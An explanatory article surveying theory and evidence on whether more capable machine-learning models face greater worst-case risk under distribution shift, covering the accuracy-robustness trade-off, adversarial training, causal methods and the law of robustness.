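# Does higher capability increase worst-case risk under distribution shift?

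## What capability, distribution shift and worst-case risk mean

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It happens when a hospital replaces its scanners, or when fraudsters change their methods after a detector has been trained on the old ones. Capability is how well a system performs under the conditions its developers built and tested it for. Some researchers hold that capability and reliability under shift trade off against each other. Others hold that capable systems tend to be more reliable under all conditions. A third view is that capable systems fail less often but do more damage when they fail.

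The disagreement matters most where one failure could be catastrophic. Developers decide whether to release a model largely from test results, and an average over test cases reveals little about conditions that are rare in the test or missing from it. This is partly because tests are small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. A test of 1,000 queries then has about a 0.1% chance of finding at least one. A million queries in deployment have a 63% chance of producing one, and a billion are practically certain to.

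That problem can arise without any shift, and it is partly tractable. Jones and colleagues measured how close each test query came to causing a failure and extrapolated from the closest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, their method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts can go wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

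### Ordinary risk and worst-case risk

A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write f for the model, P for the distribution of the training data, x for an input and y for its correct answer. The ordinary risk of f is its average loss on P:

R(f; P) = average of loss(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from P

With the 0-1 loss this is simply the error rate, and accuracy on a standard test set estimates it. For the worst-case risk one first fixes a set U of distributions that the system might face, and then takes the highest average loss over that set:

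W(f) = maximum of R(f; Q) over all distributions Q in U

Strictly, W is a supremum, since a maximum may not exist. Papers also call it robust risk or adversarial risk, among other names. If U includes P, W cannot be lower than R.

Worst-case risk, W, is the model's mean loss under the hardest distribution in the set. Because W is an average, a model with a low W may still produce a disastrous answer.

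*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) describes W as an upper bound on the risk for every test distribution in U. W guarantees nothing outside U, and someone has to choose U. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) note in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that generalization under shift is impossible without assumptions about the test distribution. This is because if U contained every conceivable distribution, one of them would put all its weight on an input that the model gets wrong, and every imperfect model would have a worst-case error of 100%. Kostin and colleagues also study a less extreme difficulty, in which the training data are compatible with several versions of U, so nobody can compute the true worst-case risk from those data.

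### Which shifts the set allows

A common choice is covariate shift, in which the inputs change in frequency but the right answer to any given input stays the same. A narrower choice fixes a list of subgroups and lets only their proportions vary. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this narrower kind of set. Worst-case risk then equals the risk on the worst single group, because the hardest mixture consists of that group alone.

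The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but only 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

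A method that protects against one set of distributions may not protect against another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that existing robust methods can degrade severely under even a modest shift within a minority group.

Adversarial perturbations give a different kind of set. An opponent may alter each input slightly, and the risk is the average of the largest loss the opponent can cause on each one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) consider the kind and amount of alteration to permit a domain-specific question. They cap the size of the change, while other researchers have permitted rotations and translations of an image.

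The last option is to allow any distribution within a given distance of P. One measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) use it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* and note that size-capped perturbations of each input are a special case of this approach.

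Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, over outcomes from Q, of the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits (0.37 nats with natural logarithms). For two identical coins, it is zero. It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping the two coins gives 0.74 bits. The divergence is infinite if an outcome, such as the coin landing on its edge, is possible under Q but has zero probability under P.

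Much of the theory also uses mutual information, a quantity closely related to KL divergence that measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin toss and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between toss and report is about 0.53 bits. This matches the earlier figure because mutual information is an average of KL divergences.

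Two theorems that seem to contradict each other show how much the answer depends on the choice of U. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, took U to be all distributions within a fixed divergence of P, such as KL divergence. For the 0-1 loss, they proved that whichever of two models has the lower ordinary risk also has the lower worst-case risk, as long as that worst-case risk is below 100%. Tsipras and colleagues took U to be small perturbations and built a classification task on which high accuracy depends on features that an attacker can flip. They proved that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

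Both results are correct. The set that Hu and colleagues used covers only shifts that make existing cases more or less common. An input that could never have occurred in training, like the coin on its edge, lies outside it. So their theorem is reassuring only about changes in how often known cases occur.

### Three meanings of "exposure"

Even with U fixed, it is unclear what it means for one model to be more exposed than another. In an invented example, model B is more capable than model A, and its users give it tasks on which a failure does twice as much harm.

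| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk | 10% | 5% |
| Worst-case risk | 30% | 28% |
| Robustness gap | 20 points | 23 points |
| Cost of one failure | 1 | 2 |
| Expected harm, ordinary conditions | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected harm, worst allowed shift | 0.30 | 0.56 |

B has a slightly lower worst-case risk than the other, but a larger robustness gap, which is worst-case risk minus ordinary risk. B's expected harm, the probability of failure multiplied by the damage a failure does, is nearly twice as high as the other's under the worst shift, although their expected harm was the same under ordinary conditions.

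The gap measures how misleading a test score is, but a small gap doesn't by itself make a model good. A model that guesses at random between two answers is wrong half the time under every shift, so its gap is zero. Someone choosing between A and B for the same job should pick B because its worst-case risk is lower.

The set in this example cannot consist of all distributions within some KL divergence of the training data. A radius of about 0.15 nats would take A from 10% to 30%, but B from 5% to only about 21%. For B to reach 28%, the set must contain a shift toward inputs that expose B's particular weaknesses.

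Expected harm, unlike the other two measures, depends on the model's tasks as well as the model. If B were given A's tasks, its expected harm under the worst shift would fall to 0.28. People who assess industrial hazards often go further and give large accidents more than proportional weight. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) borrows their rule, F × N^α ≤ k, where F is how often an accident happens, N is the number of deaths, k is a constant and the exponent α is at least 1. At α = 1 the rule caps expected harm, so an accident that kills twice as many people must happen at most half as often. At α = 2 it must happen at most a quarter as often. Model B's worst-case failure rate is two points lower than A's, which is far less than either reduction.

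### Three meanings of "necessarily"

The strongest form of the claim is that capability necessarily brings exposure in every learner, however it is built. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers any classifier, but only on one data distribution that they constructed for the purpose. Whether real data resemble that distribution is an empirical question. In *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, Tai (2026) makes a claim about any vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movement. Tai measures capability as the mutual information between the model's action and an expert's, measures robustness similarly, and argues that their sum cannot exceed a limit that depends only on the task and the attacker. Such a limit prevents both from growing indefinitely, but a system below it has room to improve both, so a gain in one need not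 be a loss in the other.

A weaker sense concerns only the best possible models. The trade-off frontier is the set of models for which one cannot lower ordinary risk without raising worst-case risk. Mehrabi and colleagues call a trade-off "fundamental" if it survives unlimited computing power and infinite training data, and *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) sets the same standard. For linear regression with squared error, Mehrabi and colleagues derive the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein set of radius ε exactly:

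W = (√R + ε × size of the weights)²

When ε = 0.5, a model with ordinary risk 1.00 and weights of size 1 has a worst-case risk of 2.25. A more accurate model with ordinary risk 0.81 but weights of size 2 has a worst-case risk of 3.61. Accuracy gained through larger weights can therefore increase worst-case risk under shift. But in a classification problem that Mehrabi and colleagues analyse, with perturbations measured by Euclidean length, one model minimises both risks, so the frontier is a single point.

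Models in actual use may fall well short of any frontier between average and worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to minimise the loss on its worst group. Its accuracy on that group was 76.9%, against 60.0% for a standard network, and its average accuracy was no lower (97.4% against 97.3%). Something like a trade-off appeared only when they also penalised large weights heavily, which raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and lowered the average to 96.6%.

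The weakest sense is a trend among existing models. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, ranked 28 language models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, and had them forecast events in a simulated strategy game. The more capable models forecast better at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of +0.67) and worse at the longest (−0.42). Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that index scores vary with release date, architecture and each company's training practices, so the correlation alone cannot isolate the cause. A trend could easily persist despite one accurate and robust model, though that model would refute a claim about every learner. Even a perfect trend among existing models would prove nothing about the best model that anyone could build.

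### Who holds which position

The three positions are partly about different quantities. All three could be true of a pair like A and B, where B has the larger gap, the lower worst-case risk and the greater expected harm.

Tai and Tsipras and colleagues argue most clearly that a conflict exists. But Tsipras and colleagues say only that an inherent tension "may exist" in general, and use the word "provably" only for the task they constructed.

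The broadest evidence for the view that capability brings robustness comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. But the paper warns that companies could pass off ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. It says more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands.

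That addition belongs to the view that failures become rarer but worse. In Yao's formal version, potential damage grows with capability, so the failure rate that society will tolerate must shrink towards zero. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) expects more capable systems to have larger impacts and companies to deploy them far more widely. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives a reason that has little to do with statistics: people now check AI output where mistakes would be costly, but as the systems improve, people will probably let them act alone, at greater scale and with more power to affect things. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly treats certain levels of capability as signs of a meaningful increase in risk unless the safeguards improve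 too.

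## The case that accuracy and robustness conflict

A learner that maximises accuracy will use every feature that helps it predict the answer in the training data. Some of those features stop being predictive after a distribution shift, and a classifier that relies on them then fails. Ignoring them would make the classifier less accurate in ordinary conditions. On this argument, the most accurate classifier is fragile because of the same features that make it accurate, so more data of the same kind would not help.

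The argument holds only if the fragile feature changes the best answer in at least some cases. Suppose one feature predicts the right answer 85% of the time and another 60%. When they disagree, the 85% feature is more likely to be right, so a classifier scored only on its number of mistakes gains nothing from the 60% feature. But many weak features together can outweigh a strong one and change the best answer.

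### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues concerns a task in which many weak clues can be combined to predict the answer, y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, which is 0.95 in their example. Each of the many other features is only a weak clue, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of η × y and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

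With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one feature matches the answer only about 51.2% of the time, but averaging the features cancels most of the noise. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses x₁ alone.

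An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here, can subtract 0.06 × y from each weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean to the wrong side of zero, so the average gives the wrong answer about 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the sign of x₁, because it is either +1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 is too small.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most

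δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so the cap is 76% for a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy, 38% at 98%, 19% at 99% and zero at 100%.

### Why the cap holds

The proof uses only the attack just described. The attack gives the weak features of a +1 example exactly the distribution that those of a −1 example had before, and vice versa. No classifier, however sophisticated, can tell from the weak features that the attack has changed them.

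1. Two numbers describe how any classifier behaves on this task. A is how often it answers against both x₁ and the weak features when they indicate the same answer. B is how often it follows x₁ when they indicate different answers.
2. Without an attack, the weak features indicate the true answer. If x₁ is right (probability p), the classifier errs with probability A. If x₁ is wrong (probability 1 − p), it errs whenever it follows x₁. Its ordinary error is therefore pA + (1 − p)B.
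3. Under attack, the weak features indicate the wrong answer. If x₁ is right, the classifier succeeds only by following x₁. If x₁ is wrong too, it succeeds only by answering against everything. Its accuracy is therefore pB + (1 − p)A.
4. Suppose the ordinary error is at most δ, and multiply both sides of that inequality by p/(1 − p). The left side becomes pB + [p²/(1 − p)]A. Since p is at least one half, this is no smaller than the accuracy under attack, which therefore cannot exceed δp/(1 − p).

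If a classifier has 1% ordinary error, then 0.05 × B ≤ 0.01, so it follows x₁ in at most 20% of conflicts with the weak features. Under attack, x₁ is right and conflicts with the weak features 95% of the time, so the classifier gets the right answer by following x₁ at most 20% × 95% = 19% of the time.

The theorem requires p to be at least 0.5 and less than 1, and the attacker must be able to change each weak feature by 2η or more. It holds for any classifier, any training data and any amount of computing power. A classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy need not lose any accuracy under attack, because using only x₁ gives 95% with or without the attack. If x₁ were right 99% of the time, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy would have a cap of 99% on its accuracy under attack, so the theorem would not require any loss.

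Tsipras and colleagues write about attackers, but their proof also holds without one. The attack changes every input with a given answer in the same way, so it produces a single shifted distribution in which the weak features' relation to the answer is reversed. The cap applies to worst-case accuracy over any set U that includes that distribution, whether an attacker or a change in the weather causes the reversal.

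### What happens on real data

Standard training can end up near the bottom of the range the theorem allows. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, reaches more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% under attack on a version of their task. When the same method is trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training), it relies on x₁ alone and has accuracy p with or without an attack.

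Their closest real analogue is a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. As they let it use more pixels that were only weakly correlated with the answer, its ordinary accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

With larger networks, the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training varied. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network had 92.2% ordinary accuracy and 0% accuracy under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy to 79.6% and raised accuracy under attack to 41.9%. On handwritten digits with a mild attack, it raised accuracy under attack from 29.5% to 95.1% without lowering ordinary accuracy. With few training examples, it sometimes improved ordinary accuracy as well. These figures show only what one training method achieved.

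One objection is that people seem to recognise images both accurately and robustly, so a classifier that does both must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that machines have beaten people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the best current models may still get their accuracy from brittle features. This second point is plausible, but it is about current models rather than what is possible.

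Real networks also probably do not use every predictive feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment on artificial data in which some features separated the classes in a simple pattern and others in a more complex one. Adversarially trained networks relied only on the simple features. Scrambling those features reduced accuracy to chance (50%), while scrambling the complex ones had no effect. When the attack was strong enough that a robust classifier would have needed both kinds, training failed and the network performed at chance. Training may therefore miss a robust solution that exists, so a network's fragility does not prove that accuracy required it.

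### A shortcut that fails after the shift

The conflict can also arise from a single strong feature. In an invented example, a hospital wants to detect a disease from scans. The shape of a shadow is a stable feature that gives the right answer 85% of the time at every hospital. A mark left by one scanner is a shortcut feature. It is right 95% of the time in training, because the hospital sends its sickest patients to that scanner, but only 10% of the time at another hospital that uses the same scanner mostly for healthy patients.

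On the training data, the most accurate rule follows the mark whenever the two features disagree. A developer could instead use the mark for a random share of patients and the shadow for the rest:

| Share of patients for whom the rule uses the shortcut | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 86% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 10% |

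Each point gained in ordinary accuracy lowers worst-case accuracy by 7.5 points. If the two features' errors are independent, no other way of combining the features does better, so these mixtures form the trade-off frontier.

If fewer than about 12% of all patients are seen under the shifted conditions, the rule that uses only the shortcut makes fewer errors overall than the rule that uses only the shadow. Whether the shortcut is a mistake then depends on how much the developer cares about the second hospital in particular.

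### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

Now suppose better training or a sharper image lets the classifier read the shadow correctly 97% of the time. When the shadow and the mark disagree, exactly one of them is right. The shadow is right more often overall, so it is also right more often in those disagreements, and the most accurate rule now ignores the mark. That rule scores 97% at both hospitals, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

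This works because the sharper reading replaces the old one. If the 97% feature were a separate clue, with errors independent of the others, the most accurate rule in training would be a majority vote among the 97% clue, the 85% clue and the mark. That vote would be right 98.7% of the time in training and 84.2% after the shift, while the 97% clue alone would score 97% in both. Some conflict would remain, because the mark would decide the vote whenever the other two clues disagreed. But 84.2% is far better than the original shortcut rule's 10%.

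A developer who makes a model rely on the scanner mark less often moves it along the frontier, so it gains robustness but loses ordinary accuracy. Finding a better stable feature moves the frontier itself and can improve both. Because "more capable" could describe either change, the argument from fragile features cannot show that every gain in capability increases exposure. For the same reason, ordinary and shifted accuracy can rise together among existing image models even if the best possible models face a trade-off.

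Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives a formula that helps to separate the two kinds of gain. Write A for ordinary accuracy and S for stability, the probability that a disturbance leaves the model's answer unchanged. Accuracy under the disturbance is then

A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S)

Let A be a model's accuracy before a disturbance and S its stability, the probability that the disturbance leaves an answer unchanged. With two possible answers, the model is right afterward if it was right and kept its answer or was wrong and switched, so its accuracy under disturbance is AS + (1 − A)(1 − S). At S = 0.9, raising A from 90% to 95% raises accuracy under disturbance from 82% to 86%. At S = 0.2, the same improvement lowers it from 26% to 23%. Higher accuracy is harmful in itself only when stability is below one half.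 Above that, a gain in accuracy can do harm only if it also reduces stability. The formula is only a rough guide to attacks, because it assumes right and wrong answers are equally easy to flip, while an attacker would target the right ones.

Results for image models are consistent with a frontier that has moved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained to resist attacks with standard models. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the robust models published in 2019 had a mean ordinary accuracy of 62.6%, and the best standard model had 87.5%. For 2024 the figures were 77.4% and 91.0%, so the gap fell from 25 points to under 14. These averages do not hold resistance to attack constant, so they cannot rule out a move along the frontier. However, the most robust ImageNet model in the comparison had 78.8% ordinary accuracy and 62.1% under attack, while the average robust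 model had 73.1% and 46.7%. This suggests that most of the robust models could have been better on both measures.

Bunzel's robust ImageNet models were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than standard models of the same design. Only two robust models in the whole collection beat their standard counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

### Would more flexible models remove the conflict?

Some of the trade-off may come from models that are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe a reply along these lines by Nakkiran. He found a severe trade-off among linear classifiers on one task and concluded that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy. Morris and colleagues also describe the Tsipras theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but its proof covers classifiers of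 any kind.

They also prove that, when there is no restriction on the classifiers' shape, the best robust classifier and the most accurate one nearly coincide under small attacks. Let ε be the size of the change the attacker can make. The robust classifier's boundary between two classes then lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary. If the latter boundary is smooth enough, the bound shrinks to a constant times ε.

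This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues assume that the data have a continuous density, which a feature that is always +1 or −1 lacks. Their constants also depend on the data, so the distance permitted to a particular attack may be large for that data. In the Tsipras task, for example, an attack of 0.06 is twice the distance of each weak feature's mean from zero. Their guarantee for finite data may also require as many as 1/ε^(3d) examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. For ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is 10³⁰ examples.

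When the attack size is fixed, training for robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for a model that learns each task from examples in its input, where the data form bell-shaped clusters. The loss of accuracy is constant, except in one special case where it is zero. However, if the distance between the classes is more than twice as far as the attacker can move an input, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

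Experiments partly support the idea that complexity helps. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that more complex models tended to be more robust to most attacks, with the exception of Pixle. Performance on shifted data did not follow the same pattern, so a defense against adversarial perturbations may do little against other shifts.

### The same conflict in control theory

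The conflict arises in control engineering even without an attacker or a shortcut. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) studies a vehicle that estimates its position from camera images. A filter combines the vehicle's predicted position with the camera's noisy measurement. The filter's gain sets how much weight the measurement gets, and engineers choose it based on the noise in their training data. The camera is noisier in rain than in clear weather.

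A simplified version with one number shows the problem. Suppose the true position has a variance of 1 around the prediction, and the camera noise has a variance of 0.25. With gain K the mean squared error is

(1 − K)² + K² × noise variance

In training, the most accurate setting is K = 0.8, with an error of 0.20, while the more cautious K = 0.4 has an error of 0.40. If heavy rain raises the noise variance to 2.5, the error becomes 1.64 for K = 0.8 and 0.76 for K = 0.4. A filter with K = 0 ignores the camera and has an error of 1 in any weather, so in heavy rain K = 0.8 is worse than having no camera.

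Al Makdah and colleagues prove a general version for linear filters with a constant gain. They define sensitivity as the rate at which error grows with camera noise, which is K² in the simplified version. On the frontier, lower error in ordinary conditions always means higher sensitivity. The Kalman filter, the standard method for minimising error when the noise level is known, is the most accurate and the most sensitive.

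In their simulation, a vehicle with the Kalman filter followed its route more closely than one with a cautious filter when the noise was at or near its original level. When the noise variance was 25 times higher, the cautious filter did better. They also tested six filters on simulated camera errors from clear and rainy weather. These errors did not follow a bell curve, but the most accurate filter was again the most sensitive.

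This theorem is closer to everyday engineering than the Tsipras task because it concerns random noise rather than an attack on each measurement. But sensitivity corresponds to the robustness gap, and a filter with a larger gap can still have the lower error after a mild shift. The theorem also takes the camera as given and the gain as constant. An engineer could move the frontier by fitting a camera that copes better with rain, or a filter that lowers its gain when the images become noisy.

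### Invariance conflicts

In *Position*, a paper that argues for causal methods in machine learning, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) give a general explanation for such conflicts. They treat robustness as a requirement for invariance, meaning that the model should perform equally well when its environment changes. But accuracy on the training distribution rewards a model for using every correlation, including those that a new environment will break. An invariance conflict occurs when one goal requires a model to ignore a feature that another goal rewards it for using. The paper applies the same explanation to fairness and privacy.

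Their remedy is to identify the features that cause the outcome, because a cause should still predict its effect in a new environment, while a scanner mark may not. They test this on 6,000 simulated patients at three hospitals by predicting who will return within 30 days of discharge. Laboratory results and hospital policy affect whether a patient returns, while a measurement artifact differs between hospitals but has no effect. To test robustness, they train models on two of the hospitals and test them on the third.

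Of the five methods, a model built on the true causal structure had the highest ordinary accuracy. A model with only partial causal knowledge, but with training data from several additional simulated hospitals, did best at the unseen hospital. Choosing between these two causal models therefore still involved a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The standard model was competitive on ordinary accuracy but was the least robust of the five.

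The simulation favours the causal model, as Binkyte and colleagues largely acknowledge. They gave the model the correct causal structure, which in practice someone would have to discover. It was also the only model that received each patient's hospital as an input, so this extra information may explain its higher accuracy. All the results come from one artificial system with one group of settings.

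Causal knowledge does not by itself remove the conflict. In the scanner example, a developer with causal knowledge would use the 85% feature and drop the 95% shortcut, but accuracy at the training hospital would still fall by ten points. Binkyte and colleagues propose judging models by their accuracy under changed conditions instead, which means choosing a different point on the same frontier. Causal knowledge moves the frontier only when it leads developers to a better stable feature, as knowledge of hospital policy may have done in the simulation. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some tensions may not be fully resolvable. They also warn that training across several environments can fail if all of them contain the same misleading correlation.

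## The case that capability brings robustness

Some researchers argue that real tasks are easier than the Tsipras task. They attribute conflicts between accuracy and robustness to too little data, too small a model or too little knowledge of causes, and a more capable system might overcome any of these.

### Images of different classes lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images of different classes are close enough for a small attack to disguise one as the other. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, where distance is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In r-separated data, an attacker who changes each pixel by less than r cannot bring a photograph of a cat closer to any photograph of a dog than to the original.

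| Dataset | Typical attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In all four datasets the distance was more than twice the attack size, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier always exists for separated data. For each class, this classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible example of that class and divides it by r to get a score. It then picks the class with the lowest score. An unaltered picture of a cat scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. A change smaller than r moves each score by less than 1, so "cat" still has the lowest score. The scores are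 locally Lipschitz, which means there is a limit on how fast they can change near each example.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to learn it. The classifier needs an input's distance to every possible image of a cat, while a developer has only the cat images in the training set. As a proof of concept, Yang and colleagues built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets.

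They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". They point out that the Tsipras task is not separated, because its bell curves overlap and its one reliable feature is sometimes wrong. The theorem also applies only to attacks at least as large as the distance between the two classes' average weak features, while typical attacks on images are much smaller than the distances in the table.

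However, these measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. In thousands of dimensions, random examples are nearly always far apart, so a finite sample can look separated even when the classes overlap. The Tsipras task, where accuracy and robustness provably conflict, would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attack changes each feature by only 0.06. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but argue that close pairs of images from different classes are at least too rare to appear in the test sets.

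### Why robust training still costs accuracy

Training for robustness often lowers accuracy, which needs explaining if a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists. Yang and colleagues found that some training methods do not make the network smooth enough, while others do but generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its training images, but much less so on new ones. It classified 99.8% of training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack, it classified about 93% of training images correctly and 43.5% of new ones.

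To narrow the gap, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. They combined it with TRADES, a method that penalises a network when small changes to an input alter its output. On images of house numbers, dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. A standard network with dropout still had higher ordinary accuracy (96.7%). On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and with plain adversarial training, dropout slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

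Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how a shortage of data can create a conflict between accuracy and robustness even if the true rule has both. In their simplest example, a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features, and the true weights are 4, 0 and 1. The only training example contains just the third feature, so the model learns that weight correctly. Any values for the other two weights would fit this example, and the training method picks the smallest, setting both to 0.

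The developer adds a second, correctly labelled example in which the first two features are both 1 and the answer is 4. The smallest weights that fit it are 2 and 2. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first in real data, the average squared error rises from 16 to 44. The error rises because the data are too limited to determine which of the two features matters. With enough varied examples, the model would recover all three weights.

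Adversarial training adds examples in a similar way. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less as the labelled training set grew. This suggests that the loss in accuracy might disappear with unlimited data, but it could also level off above zero.

Their remedy is robust self-training. A standard model first labels a large number of unlabelled images, and a second model then trains for robustness on both the original images and these new ones. For linear regression without noise, they prove that this never makes ordinary error worse than the standard model's. The second model's error under attack is also equal to its ordinary error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data. In practice they used 500,000 extra images with CIFAR-10:

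| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness, so a developer with the same extra images could do better on both than the earlier robust models did. But the best robust model's ordinary accuracy was still 4.6 points below that of a standard model trained with those images. The extra images improved robustness only when the developer trained for it.

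For rotations and small shifts of the image, robustness did not conflict with ordinary accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random alterations raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9% and ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised both further.

### Smooth fitting needs many more parameters

Having too few parameters could also make a model fragile. A model's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. A model with a low constant is smooth, so a small perturbation cannot change its output much.

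It takes only about n adjustable parameters to fit n data points exactly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Let p be the number of parameters and σ² the noise level, meaning the average variance of the answer for a given input. If a model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by an amount ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

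(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

This leaves out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the square root is 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 1 for a model with a million. Having a hundred times as many parameters therefore lowers the minimum steepness by a factor of ten.

The argument is easiest to follow when the answers are random and each is either +1 or −1:

1. The law assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. It means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.
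2. Such a function is therefore very unlikely to match random answers. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the chance that it fits all n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. Among N different functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large.
4. A model with p parameters can represent roughly as many distinct functions as a list with log N ≈ p. A smooth fit is therefore likely only if p is at least about nd/L².

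*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to distributions without this property. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) recovers the original rate with different constants and extends the law to other settings, such as data in which each point can depend on earlier ones.

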